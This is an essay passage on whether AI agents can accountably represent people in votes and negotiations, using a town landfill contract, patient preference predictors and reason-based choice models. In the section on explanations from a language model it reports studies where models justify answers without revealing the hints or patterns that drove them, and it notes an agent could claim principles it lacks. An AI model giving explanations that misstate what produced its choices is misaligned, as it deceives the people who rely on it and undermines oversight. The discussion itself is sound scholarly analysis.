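Fulay and colleagues, who want to test agents on company votes, give the example of someone who generally supports climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in. Ready-made voting policies can't express that, and an agent could. They propose estimating the support for a proposal among a fund's investors as

support = Σ *vᵢ* × *πᵢ*,

where *vᵢ* is investor *i*'s share of the money in the fund, and *πᵢ* is the probability that investor *i* would vote in favour.

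They leave open whether the fund should use the probabilities or first round each one to a yes or no. This can greatly change the result. Suppose 1,000 investors have equal shares, and the agents give each a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. Adding the probabilities gives 60% support, while rounding first gives 100%. Rounding gives the best single guess about each investor, but here it greatly overstates the group's support.

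When votes are weighted by money, agents can also represent most people accurately and still get a large share of the vote wrong. If 1% of the investors own 30% of the fund, agents could be right about the other 99% of investors and still cast 30% of the votes for the wrong side. Fulay and colleagues describe a proposal and a research plan, so there are no results yet from agents voting for investors.

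Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before the local elections in May 2026, almost 5% of British voters had asked a chatbot how to vote. A chatbot that recommends a party has much the same task as a representative agent, because both have to work out from someone's opinions how they should vote.

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025, *AP warns*). The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. These were two of the fifteen parties in parliament, and polls gave them just over a third of the vote combined (torre.news, *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*).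 The chatbots almost never mentioned some other parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when the user's opinions exactly matched one of those parties' positions.

The authority did not think the bias was deliberate. The Jakarta Post (2025), in *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, quotes the authority's view that the faults follow from how chatbots work. Chatbots may know more about parties that get more attention. Erikson describes a follow-up study, conducted before the March 2026 municipal elections, in which chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish analysis that also found chatbots favouring certain parties.

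The Dutch test compared chatbots with voting guides, not with how people voted. A voter may choose a party she agrees with less because she trusts its leader, but that wouldn't explain why a chatbot overlooked a party whose positions exactly matched the user's. A voter who was given PVV could have found the answer plausible, since many people vote for it. As with Fell's agents, the bias became visible only when somebody compared many answers.

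### When preferences change

Edelman and colleagues criticise agents that extrapolate from past preferences for treating those preferences as static. How serious this problem is depends on why people's answers change.

People sometimes answer the same question differently without any lasting change of mind. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. Converse's interviews suggest that political answers vary in a similar way. He also found that party loyalty was much more stable than opinions on particular policies.

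An agent can deal with short-term variation in someone's answers by giving more weight to what she usually says than to her latest answer. If the change is lasting, it should discard the old answers instead. The agent can't tell which has happened from two different answers. A third answer would help, because someone who has changed her mind will probably repeat the second.

Lasting changes are more dangerous in a vote because a single event often moves many people in the same direction. Suppose a survey last year correctly recorded that 5,200 of the 10,000 residents would support a site like this one. Since then, a similar site in another town has leaked, and 8% of the supporters have turned against the idea, leaving 4,784. Agents that use last year's survey are right about almost 96% of residents, but they approve a package that most residents now oppose.

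Discussion can change opinions even faster. In September 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend reading balanced briefings, questioning experts and talking in small groups as part of an experiment called America in One Room. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%. A record of their views from Thursday would have misrepresented many of them by Sunday. People's preferred budgets also changed in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, even when an agent did the debating. Fulay and colleagues say it is still unknown whether agents could reproduce the result of a real discussion.

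A record can also be wrong about a new situation even when the person hasn't changed. In Fell's study, one participant opposed discounted energy tariffs for poorer households during the interview. The agent had this in its description, so it opposed a later proposal that included one, but the participant was neutral. The agents also did particularly badly on car charging, which the interviews hadn't covered. Ahn and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale with a model trained on 170 social science experiments. On their measure of how well it told people apart, it scored 7.6% on those experiments and 0.7% on 40 new ones.

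### Interviewing people again

An agent can interview its owner again instead of relying on an old record. Fulay and colleagues recommend regular updates, plus extra questions before votes on important subjects. They acknowledge a trade-off between the time people spend teaching an agent and how well it represents them.

A two-hour interview is longer than the nurse's entire attention budget of ninety minutes, and interviewing all 20,000 residents would take 40,000 hours. Shorter interviews might be nearly as good. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of conversation, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But those 24 minutes came from all parts of a long interview, so a real 24-minute interview might cover fewer subjects. Interviewing the whole town for 24 minutes each would still take 8,000 hours each time.

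An agent could instead ask only what has changed. "Do you still work nights?" takes a few seconds to answer and would correct the nurse's record on noise. Knowing what to ask is hard, because a change that seems unrelated to the contract, such as a new baby, could affect her views on several clauses. Questions can also influence the answers, as when some of Fell's participants adopted their agents' opinions.

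If the council only needs the right result, it can save much more time by interviewing a random sample. In the leak example, suppose it asks 500 of the 10,000 residents whether they support the package and compares their answers with their agents' predictions. It should find about 21 wrong predictions, all for people who have turned against the site. That is 4.2% of the sample, so the council can lower its estimate of support from 52% to 47.8%. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, compared with 4.4 for an ordinary poll of 500 people, because the old records are still right about nearly everyone.

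At five minutes each, these interviews would take about 42 hours, and the council would know that the package no longer had a majority. But it wouldn't know which of the other 9,500 residents had changed their minds. An agent negotiating for a resident who had changed her mind would keep accepting terms she no longer wanted.

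## Accountability when preferences are separated from reasons

A resident who learned that her agent had accepted terms she no longer wanted would probably ask it why. The agent could show her last year's survey, in which she supported a similar site, but the survey recorded only her choices. If it had also recorded that she supported the site because she thought the site couldn't leak, she could tell the agent that this reason no longer held after the leak in the other town.

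### What an accountable agent would have to do

Mark Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or the voters. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A councillor who negotiates with the developer can be accountable in this sense, because residents can ask her at a public meeting why she gave way on the lorries and vote her out if they dislike the answer.

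An agent can be accurate without being accountable. If the nurse's agent predicts her preference about every offer correctly but can't explain any of its choices, she gets what she wants but has nobody to question. The councillor may misjudge what residents want but still be accountable for it. Publishing the agent's code and all its votes would make it transparent, but nobody would have to answer questions about them. If the nurse signed a form allowing the agent to act for her, she authorised it, but that doesn't settle whether it acted well.

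In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin argues that neither authorisation nor accountability is enough to define representation, because authorisation concerns only how it begins and accountability only how it ends. In her account, a representative acts in the interest of the people she represents and stays responsive to them. The representative may sometimes go against their wishes, but then needs a good explanation of why their wishes differ from their interest.

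People have long disagreed about how often she may do so. A *delegate* does what the people she represents tell her to do, while a *trustee* uses her own judgement about what is best for them. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that he would betray them if he sacrificed his judgement to their opinion. If the farmer asks why his delegate rejected the clay cover, she can reply that he told her to. A trustee who accepted it would have to give him reasons, such as the engineers' finding that leaks are unlikely. An agent that extrapolates can't give either answer, because the farmer gave it no instructions about the clay and it only predicted that he would accept the cover, without judging whether he should.

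Some representatives need less supervision. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge describes voters who choose someone with the right aims and then leave her to follow her own principles. She calls this *gyroscopic* representation, because a gyroscope keeps its direction without anyone steering it. Voters can listen to a candidate explain her principles before they choose her. An agent built from a list of past choices has no principles to explain, so people can't judge it this way before leaving it to act for them. Most of Fell's participants were happy with agents that could go on to misrepresent them, which suggests that a good impression of an agent is a poor substitute for hearing its principles.

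### Ana and Ben

The case against agents that act on preferences alone runs as follows.

1. A representative is accountable to people only if it can justify its choices to them.
2. Justifying a choice means giving reasons that those people could accept or contest.
3. A record of preferences contains no reasons.
4. Different reasons can fit the same record and lead to different preferences about a new outcome.
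5. So a record of preferences can't justify a choice about a new outcome.

Two people can make the same choices for different reasons. For example, a council consults two residents, Ana and Ben, on a sawmill, a racetrack and a gravel pit, all noisy and all on farmland. Both reject all three, Ana because she can't stand noise and Ben because he wants to keep the farmland. A company then proposes a silent warehouse on farmland, which Ana would accept and Ben would not. An agent that has only their identical records must make the same prediction for both.

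We can quantify this with the random-utility model. Suppose any project is worth 1 to each of them because of the jobs it brings, and no project is worth 0. Ana subtracts 3 if a project is noisy, and Ben subtracts 3 if it uses farmland. A third set of weights, which divides the blame equally, fits their votes just as well.

| | Noise | Farmland | Chance of accepting a noisy project on farmland | Chance of accepting the silent warehouse on farmland |
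|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −3 | 0 | 2% | 84% |
| Ben | 0 | −3 | 2% | 2% |
| Agent that divides the blame | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2% | 31% |

The agent votes against the warehouse on behalf of both Ana and Ben, but it is right about Ben only by luck. Asking them about another hundred noisy projects on farmland wouldn't help it tell their reasons apart, because every project would still combine noise with farmland. Asking about one noisy project on an old car park would help, since Ana would reject it and Ben would accept it.

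This gives defenders of preference records a good reply. With more varied questions, an agent could tell Ana from Ben without asking either for a reason, and a record that covered every possible outcome would leave nothing to extrapolate. But nobody has time to supply such a record, and a company can always propose something that differs from earlier projects in a way that never mattered before. Even a complete record would help only with prediction. If Ben asked why his agent had rejected the warehouse, it could truthfully say that he ranks the warehouse below having no project, but that would give him nothing to examine or dispute.

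### When a group has no reason for its decision

A group may be unable to give a reason for its decision even when every member has one. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three councillors vote on a package that includes the clay cover. They agree that the town should sign if and only if the clay will hold and the fee is large enough.

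| | Will the clay hold? | Is the fee large enough? | Should the town sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The council rejects the package by two votes to one. If the developer asks the town's agent why, the agent can't say that the clay would leak or that the fee is too small, because most councillors think the clay would hold and most think the fee is large enough.

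The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it must work for any consistent views the members hold, treat all members alike and treat all questions alike. The council could vote only on the two questions about the clay and the fee, and accept whatever follows. It would then sign the package for reasons it could state, although two of its three members oppose signing. If it votes only on the package, as it must when it collects only preferences, it follows its members' wishes but has no shared reason to give.

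The missing reasons also matter for the next offer. A larger fee would win over the second councillor and a safer cover would win over the third, so either change would produce a majority for signing. An agent that has only the result of the vote can't tell the developer which changes would help.

### Judging representatives by results

Many voters never listen to a government's reasons. They vote it out when times are bad and keep it when times are good, and a government that expects this has an incentive to produce good results. Similarly, the nurse could delete her agent after a noisy summer without asking it to explain its choices. If this is enough for accountability, a representative doesn't have to justify what it does.

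Bovens's definition of accountability includes a duty to explain, so it rules out accountability through sanctions alone, but a definition doesn't show that sanctions alone would work badly. Sanctions work best when results are strong evidence about whoever is responsible, and a single contract is weak evidence. Suppose a good negotiating agent gets a satisfactory contract 70% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and the town initially considers the two kinds equally likely. After one unsatisfactory contract, the chance that its agent is poor rises only from 50% to about 63%. After ten contracts, four of them satisfactory, the chance would be about 85%, but a town doesn't sign that many thirty-year leases.

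A personal agent is even harder to judge by results. Its vote is one of 20,000 and almost never changes the outcome, so a bad contract is hardly any evidence that it voted badly. The threat of deletion also doesn't deter a program the way losing office deters a politician, although losing customers may deter the company that runs it.

The nurse's power to dismiss her agent still has some value because she can use it on any day, whereas voters may have to wait years to remove a councillor. But she first has to notice that something is wrong, and dismissing the agent doesn't cancel a contract that the town has already signed. If the agent can't explain its vote, she also doesn't know whether a replacement built from the same record would do better.

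### Voting without giving reasons

In a secret ballot, the nurse can support night-time machinery for a good reason, a bad one or none, and she doesn't have to explain her vote, so it may seem odd to demand more of software that votes in her place. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, a working paper since retitled *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, point out that secret voting protects people from coercion while public voting makes them accountable. If a file stated how the nurse would vote and why, an employer with a stake in the project could use it to put pressure on her.

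A resident has a right to keep her reasons from her neighbours, but her agent still has to explain its reasons to her, which it can do in private. A single agent that bargains for the whole town, however, exercises power over 20,000 people and has to answer to all of them. Members of parliament are in a similar position, and they generally vote in public.

If an agent has to give reasons for its owner's preferences, getting those reasons can burden the owner. *Responsibility and the limits of patient choice* considers a proposal under which patients would have to justify refusing a treatment. It notes that people with reasonable grounds may struggle to put them into words, and that having to try may cause them unnecessary stress. Some grounds are also hard to defend to anyone else, such as a phobia of hospitals that would make a long stay miserable. If the nurse's agent asked for her reasons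 on every clause, it would use up much of the ninety minutes it was supposed to save.

People can also agree on an outcome while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Cass Sunstein defends such agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), partly because they save time and let people with different principles live together. The nurse and the mechanic both want night-time machinery, and they don't have to settle whether her sleep matters more than his job. On this view, leaving out reasons could be a strength of preference records.

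But Sunstein's main examples are judges, who still give modest reasons for their decisions even when they avoid grand theories. Such an agreement also covers only the case being decided. If the developer offers night-time machinery that needs no workers, the nurse still has her reason for wanting it, but the mechanic no longer does. An agent that had recorded only their agreement would accept the offer on behalf of both.

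### What a list of choices mixes together

Edelman and colleagues object more broadly that models of value consisting only of preferences represent every influence on a choice in the same way, whether it is a considered value, an impulse, an addiction or social pressure. When someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. If the mechanic once supported night work only because his boss was watching, his agent would go on supporting it after his boss had gone.

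Economists have tried to filter out distorted choices, for example by excluding those made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody first has to decide what counts as a distortion, and can't do so from a list of preferences alone. The council would face the same problem if it told its agents to ignore votes residents had cast under pressure, because the agents couldn't tell from the votes alone which ones those were.

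They also argue that preference models make reasoned disagreements look like differences of taste. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants to limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. Each could question the other's argument and perhaps change its mind, but a preference model records only that they rank two policies in opposite orders. Likewise, when a society turns against slavery, the model shows only that one ranking has replaced another, and cannot distinguish moral progress from a change of fashion.

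This applies most strongly to agents that work from choices alone. People often say why they want something in interviews and letters. The agents built by Park and colleagues drew on two-hour interviews, and the lorry driver's agent would have years of letters. Edelman and colleagues find plain text inadequate too, because it can mix values with things like political slogans and leaves a language model to work out how they fit together. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for using slurs they have reclaimed.

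This seems too pessimistic in the lorry driver's case. If he wrote that he wants the soil removed because children play in the stream below the site, his letter contains a reason he could confirm or withdraw. It is harder to know whether his agent would act on that reason.

### Explanations from a language model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of almost any choice, so an agent could answer every question its owner asked. But the explanation may have little to do with what produced the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models often followed this pattern to a wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported a similar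 problem in later models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When those models used a hint the researchers had added to the question, they usually didn't say so.

If Ana asked why her agent had voted against the warehouse, it might say that she has always wanted to protect farmland. This fits all three of her votes and would convince anyone but Ana. If the agent had voted for the warehouse, it could have said that she has only ever objected to noise, which fits them equally well. Since the agent could have justified either vote this way, its explanation doesn't show that it had any reason to prefer one to the other.

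People also make up reasons for what they have done. Revel and Pénigaud accept this but still see a difference between a person who deceives herself and a model that generates a probable response. Judges and elected officials are supposed to care about the principles they apply, and others can hold them responsible if they apply those principles badly. Revel and Pénigaud also draw on List and Pettit's later work on corporate agents such as churches and companies. Other people can deal with such a group because it maintains a coherent picture of itself and they know what to expect from it. Revel and Pénigaud think language models can't maintain such a picture of themselves.

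The argument about responsibility seems right about the software, since a program has nothing to lose, but it doesn't rule out holding others responsible. The company that supplies an agent could pay for its mistakes, and a councillor who decided to use the agent could lose her seat.

An invented explanation can still be useful if the owner reads it in time. When Ana's agent tells her that she wants to protect farmland, she can correct the agent, and it can change its vote. But this takes attention, and if the developer sent a new offer every ten minutes, the nurse couldn't check her agent's explanation of every response.

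### When agents do the deliberating

Philosophers have also asked what people would lose if agents represented them well. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge several uses of language models by six democratic values:

- the equal standing of citizens;
- control over those who act in citizens' name, which includes holding them to account;
- taking part in political life;
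- settling conflicts in a way that the losers can accept;
- changing one's preferences through contact with others;
- making better decisions by pooling what people know.

They grant that agents might follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and think the experiment is worth running. But they conclude that having AI agents as political representatives seems like a bad idea on first principles.

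A resident who leaves politics to an agent gets no practice in it. She also doesn't hear the farmer talk about his well, which might have persuaded her to accept a smaller fee. Lazar and Manuali think designers could deal with changing preferences by letting people update their answers during the process. But they don't think this would replace the exchange between people, which they value for its own sake and because it helps people compromise. They also doubt that agents would be as varied in their thinking as citizens, or would come up with the new information and proposals that political conflict produces.

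How much of this the town would lose by using agents depends on what would happen without them. The nurse probably can't attend a public meeting, so she loses no conversation by using an agent unless the council holds fewer meetings because agents exist. Anthis and colleagues found a small difference between debating and sending an agent, but nobody in their experiment talked to another person, so the result can't show how much the town would lose. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people become willing to compromise mainly when they meet face to face.

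Lazar and Manuali are also concerned about people on the losing side. After an ordinary majority vote, the losers can see how the result came about, which gives them a reason to accept it. If a language model writes a compromise from everyone's comments, nobody can inspect how it got from one to the other, and running the model again might produce a different compromise. This objection is weaker when agents only predict votes and the council counts them by majority rule, since anyone can check the count. But if a package passed by 5,120 predicted votes to 4,880, the losers could still doubt the predictions, and a recount would only add up the same ones.

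Revel and Pénigaud argue that even a very accurate system shouldn't make binding decisions. They say there is no exact collective will to discover, because what a group appears to want depends on how someone asks its members and combines their answers. A government that claimed to know precisely what the people wanted could silence its opponents in the people's name. They propose *AI Reflectors*, tools that would help people think an issue through in private and then summarise what everyone had written. The summary would suggest a general direction to citizens and politicians without prescribing how to follow it.

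They compare these tools with *citizens' assemblies*, in which a diverse group meets to study an issue and make recommendations. AI Reflectors could include far more people and might be freer from organisers who decide the agenda. Assemblies are better at taking responsibility because their members get to know one another, act as a group and stand behind their proposals, while no group stands behind a language model's summary. Revel and Pénigaud follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in separating informal public discussion, where people discover problems and arguments, from the institutions that make binding decisions and justify them in public. Like Lazar and Manuali, they would use AI in the informal discussion.

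Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, are more optimistic about using predictions in government. They distinguish between AI as a source of knowledge and AI as part of the decision procedure, and between predicting preferences and inferring values. Policymakers could use predictions to find likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about what the public would accept, and help justify a proposal. Lim and Savulescu consider the common worries about AI in policymaking legitimate, but argue that such uses can reduce or avoid them.

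If the council used predictions in this way, residents could still question councillors, but a prediction by itself would be a weak justification. If the farmer were told that 60% of his neighbours would probably accept the clay cover, he would learn that he was likely to lose, but not why they thought the risk to his well was acceptable.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient is unconscious or too ill to make decisions. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to make the choice the patient would have made. McFarland (2025) describes this as guesswork and says the surrogate's own interpretations and biases inevitably shape it. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of demographically similar people. A later proposal, the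 P4, would train a language model on information about the individual patient, such as health records, interviews and emails.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the P4 against its critics. They haven't finished their own prototype, but they report that other researchers built a similar system with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. Those researchers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier criticised the P4.

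Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argued that such systems don't respect patients' autonomy. As Earp and colleagues summarise the objection, respecting a patient requires understanding her personal reasons for her preferences, which people learn by knowing her and the story of her life. The original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, had already described the disagreement over whether a surrogate respects a patient simply by making the choice she would have made, or whether it also matters how the surrogate arrives at that choice.

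*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* draws a related distinction between a prediction based on patterns in someone's data, however detailed, and a preference that she formed, thought about and authorised others to use. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, suggests that attitudes to prediction may depend on what people mean by autonomy. Neither a prediction nor a relative's guess supports an unconscious patient's autonomy if autonomy means making one's own decisions, but a more accurate prediction helps if it means that decisions fit one's own preferences.

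Earp and colleagues reply that it can be enough to know what a patient wants. Suppose a grandfather has a view about whether he should receive treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect that view without knowing exactly why he holds it. They also think a model could help identify a patient's reasons. It might cite an email from 1990 in which the patient wrote about a friend's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that. The family could weigh the email against everything else they know about him. The email would be relevant evidence whether or not the model had based its prediction on it.

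The grandfather is an easy case because he has a preference about exactly the situation he is in. Reasons matter more when a patient never considered the situation, as Earp and colleagues' account of what the P4 should predict helps to show. They agree with one of their critics that it should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused them because of an irrational fear. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient just because a terror of needles had always made her refuse them. But another patient might have refused the same drugs because she didn't want to prolong her life. The two patients would look as alike as Ana and Ben on a list of past refusals, so a system that is supposed to treat them differently needs information about why they refused.

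Under the P4 proposal, surrogates and doctors would treat the prediction as one piece of evidence and remain responsible for the decision, so somebody could still explain it and face the consequences. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, in Bioethics Today, objects that a medical team might feel bound to follow the prediction even if the family disagreed, because courts have given priority to substituted judgement where it is available. Relatives might also feel that they had to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to support their views when they disagree with doctors, and that using the P4 would generally be optional. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose instead using such systems to help determine a patient's best interests,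 which they regard as less controversial.

The case for prediction is stronger in a hospital than in the town. An unconscious patient can't answer questions and may have no relatives, so the alternative may be a guess by someone who hardly knows her. Most residents can answer at least a few questions about the contract. A resident's agent would also cast the vote without a surrogate or doctor to take responsibility for it. The town could have a person review each prediction before it counted, as in the hospital, but it would need reviewers for 20,000 agents, and they would need more time than the nurse has.

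## Designs that make a representative agent answerable

An agent's vote is easier to review if its owner's record contains reasons as well as past votes. For example, if Ben had recorded "keep the farmland" as a reason, a reviewer could confirm in seconds that the warehouse his agent rejected would stand on farmland.

### From reasons to rankings

To use a stored reason, an agent needs a rule that leads from reasons to a ranking of outcomes. Dietrich and List (2013) supply one in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. In their model, a reason is something that is true of some outcomes and false of others, such as "this project is noisy", and only some reasons move a particular person at a particular time. Let *M*(*x*) be the set of reasons that move her and are true of outcome *x*. Then

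she ranks *x* at least as high as *y* if and only if *M*(*x*) ≥ *M*(*y*),

where ≥ is her *weighing relation*, which ranks sets of reasons against each other. In the simplest case, every reason has a positive or negative weight and she adds the weights up.

Ana and Ben can share the earlier weights of 1 for jobs, −3 for noise and −3 for lost farmland, because they differ only in which of these three effects they care about. Both care about jobs, but only Ana cares about noise and only Ben cares about farmland.

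| Project | Reasons true of it | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill on farmland | Jobs, noise, farmland | −2 | −2 |
| Silent warehouse on farmland | Jobs, farmland | 1 | −2 |
| Noisy workshop on an old car park | Jobs, noise | −2 | 1 |
| No project | None | 0 | 0 |

With this record, an agent can predict both votes on the warehouse, and its owner can redo the sum. Ben can also dispute the sum. If he tells the agent that the field has been under concrete for years, or that farmland no longer matters to him, his total for the warehouse rises to 1 and his vote changes.

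The model has two assumptions. First, a person is indifferent between two outcomes if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, when a new reason starts to motivate her, her ranking of two outcomes stays the same unless that reason is true of at least one of them. Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can describe a person's preferences across all changes in her motivating reasons if and only if both assumptions hold.

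An agent can use the second assumption to decide which predictions to revisit. If noise starts to bother Ben too, his agent has to reconsider the workshop, but not the choice between the silent warehouse and no project. Dietrich and List consider an apparent exception, a diner who starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux and then changes his mind about two restaurants that serve no wine. They reply that he must also have started to care about sophisticated food. So when one reason in a record changes, an agent should check whether others have changed too.

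An agent that asks about reasons two at a time can end up with circular weights. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a car buyer ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed, in each case when only those two properties matter to her. The circle is possible because every car on the market has exactly two of the three properties. It would disappear if she also had to rank cars with only one property each while all three mattered to her, so an agent could ask her about imaginary cars of that kind.

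Recorded reasons also help to show why people disagree. Ana and Ben disagree about the warehouse because different reasons move them, so they could discuss whether the loss of a field should count. Two people who both count that loss might still disagree because one gives it a weight of −3 and the other −0.5. They would have to discuss how many jobs a field is worth. Dietrich and List leave open whether discussion can change such weights.

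None of this shows that a vote was good. Dietrich and List distinguish the reasons that move a person from the reasons that ought to, and their model doesn't identify which reasons ought to. If the mechanic supported night work because his boss was watching, an accurate record would include that reason. But he could then read the record and tell his agent to ignore that reason.

### How a few reasons can rank many packages

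If a resident cares about five yes-or-no matters, such as whether the water stays clean, each of the 531,441 packages falls under one of at most 32 sets of reasons, and she only has to rank those sets. Ranking 32 sets takes at least 118 comparisons in the worst case, or about 20 minutes at ten seconds each. If her weights add up, five numbers, one for each matter, are enough to rank the sets.

Reasons can also be simpler than the clauses they apply to. The shopkeeper prefers machinery to run round the clock if the town gets a yearly fee, but only by day if it gets a lump sum, so no fixed scores for the noise options could describe his preferences. Scores for three reasons can describe them, for example 3 for a yearly fee, 2 for extra income from night hours and −1 for noise at night.

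| Package | Total |
|---|---|
| Yearly fee, round the clock | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| Yearly fee, by day | 3 |
| Lump sum, by day | 0 |
| Lump sum, round the clock | −1 |

This is the ranking he gave. If the developer now offers a yearly fee that doesn't rise with the hours, the totals are 3 by day and 2 round the clock, so the agent predicts he would prefer daytime machinery. An agent that had stored only "round the clock if there is a yearly fee" would wrongly predict that he would prefer round the clock.

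Dietrich and List (2015) develop the point about new situations in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, where a reason can concern the situation as well as the option. For example, the shopkeeper might refuse a package as the developer's first offer but accept it as the final one. The Paris School of Economics says in its summary of the paper that a ranking fitted to someone's past choices only "postdicts" them.

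Somebody still has to work out which reasons are true of each package. Engineers, for example, have to determine whether the water stays clean under a clay cover. If the agents misread the survey, they will misrepresent everyone who cares about water. But one engineer could check that fact for the whole town, which is far less work than checking thousands of separate predictions.

### Moral graphs

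In the examples so far, the reasons and weights were already known. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a way to collect reasons, called *moral graph elicitation*, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted to learn which values a chatbot should follow when it answers difficult questions. Participants picked one of three questions, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method then has five steps.

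1. A chatbot interviews the participant about what matters in the reply. If the participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it may ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
2. The chatbot writes a *values card*, which lists what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. It leaves out criteria that are only means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend needs it to be open, but what they value is intimacy. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.
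3. A language model writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person became wiser. A wiser value clarifies what was important in the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one.
4. If most of the participants who judge a move agree that it was a gain in wisdom in a particular context, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.
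5. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for ranking web pages, scores the values in each context. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value with a high score.

Suppose ten people judge value A wiser than B, and three others judge D wiser than A. A simple count would put A first by ten votes to three. PageRank passes A's support on to D, so D comes first. This lets a few people with relevant experience improve on a popular answer, but it also gives those three people a lot of influence.

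Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision named one value more often than any other. That value rose towards the top of the PageRank scores as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

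At the end, each participant saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. They were judging only the position of one value among 85, but the paper's abstract says that 89% found the graph fair, and Edelman and colleagues later apply the figure to both the process and the output. About the same share felt that the process represented them well, but people can feel well represented by an agent that later misjudges them.

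Participants were almost exactly as likely to approve a value from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It may also mean the cards are rather vague, and a card that suits abortion, homework and weapons equally well might not help an agent much with a question about clay.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this. One test would be to show some participants a story in which the change runs the other way. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, so these remain early results from the method's inventors.

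The town's problem is also harder than the trial's, because no participant in the trial stood to lose money or clean water if another person's value was chosen. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, and that people can't settle these by finding a wiser value. They suggest using separate models for different people in such cases, or holding a vote. The town can sign only one contract, so a dispute between the farmer and people who want a larger fee might still end in a vote.

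### Negotiating from a model of values

Edelman and colleagues propose giving structured models of this kind to agents that represent a population. If a company's AI planned infrastructure that affected millions of people, the agents would negotiate limits on it in real time and produce justifications that others could audit. Agents could also commit to one another to uphold particular values. If the town's agent committed to protecting drinking water no matter what it was offered, the developer's agent could work out how the town's agent would respond to offers nobody had made yet. A dishonest agent could claim principles it doesn't have, and Edelman and colleagues list preventing this as an open question.

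Suppose the developer offers to clean the polluted soil with a chemical treatment no resident has heard of. The town's agent rejects it because residents want safe wells and the engineers can't rule out a leak. An auditor could check that the residents' records show they want safe wells and that the survey supports the claim about leaks. She could also check that the residents' weights lead to a rejection, but only if the agent calculates its choices from those weights, as in Dietrich and List's model. If a language model reads the values cards and then writes both a decision and an explanation, the explanation may be made up.

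An auditor can test whether a reason decided the agent's vote by changing the record. In Ben's case, she could delete the farmland reason from a copy of his file and rerun the agent. If it still rejected the warehouse, either farmland hadn't decided the vote or the agent had inferred the reason again from his old votes. She could then remove the old votes too and repeat the test.

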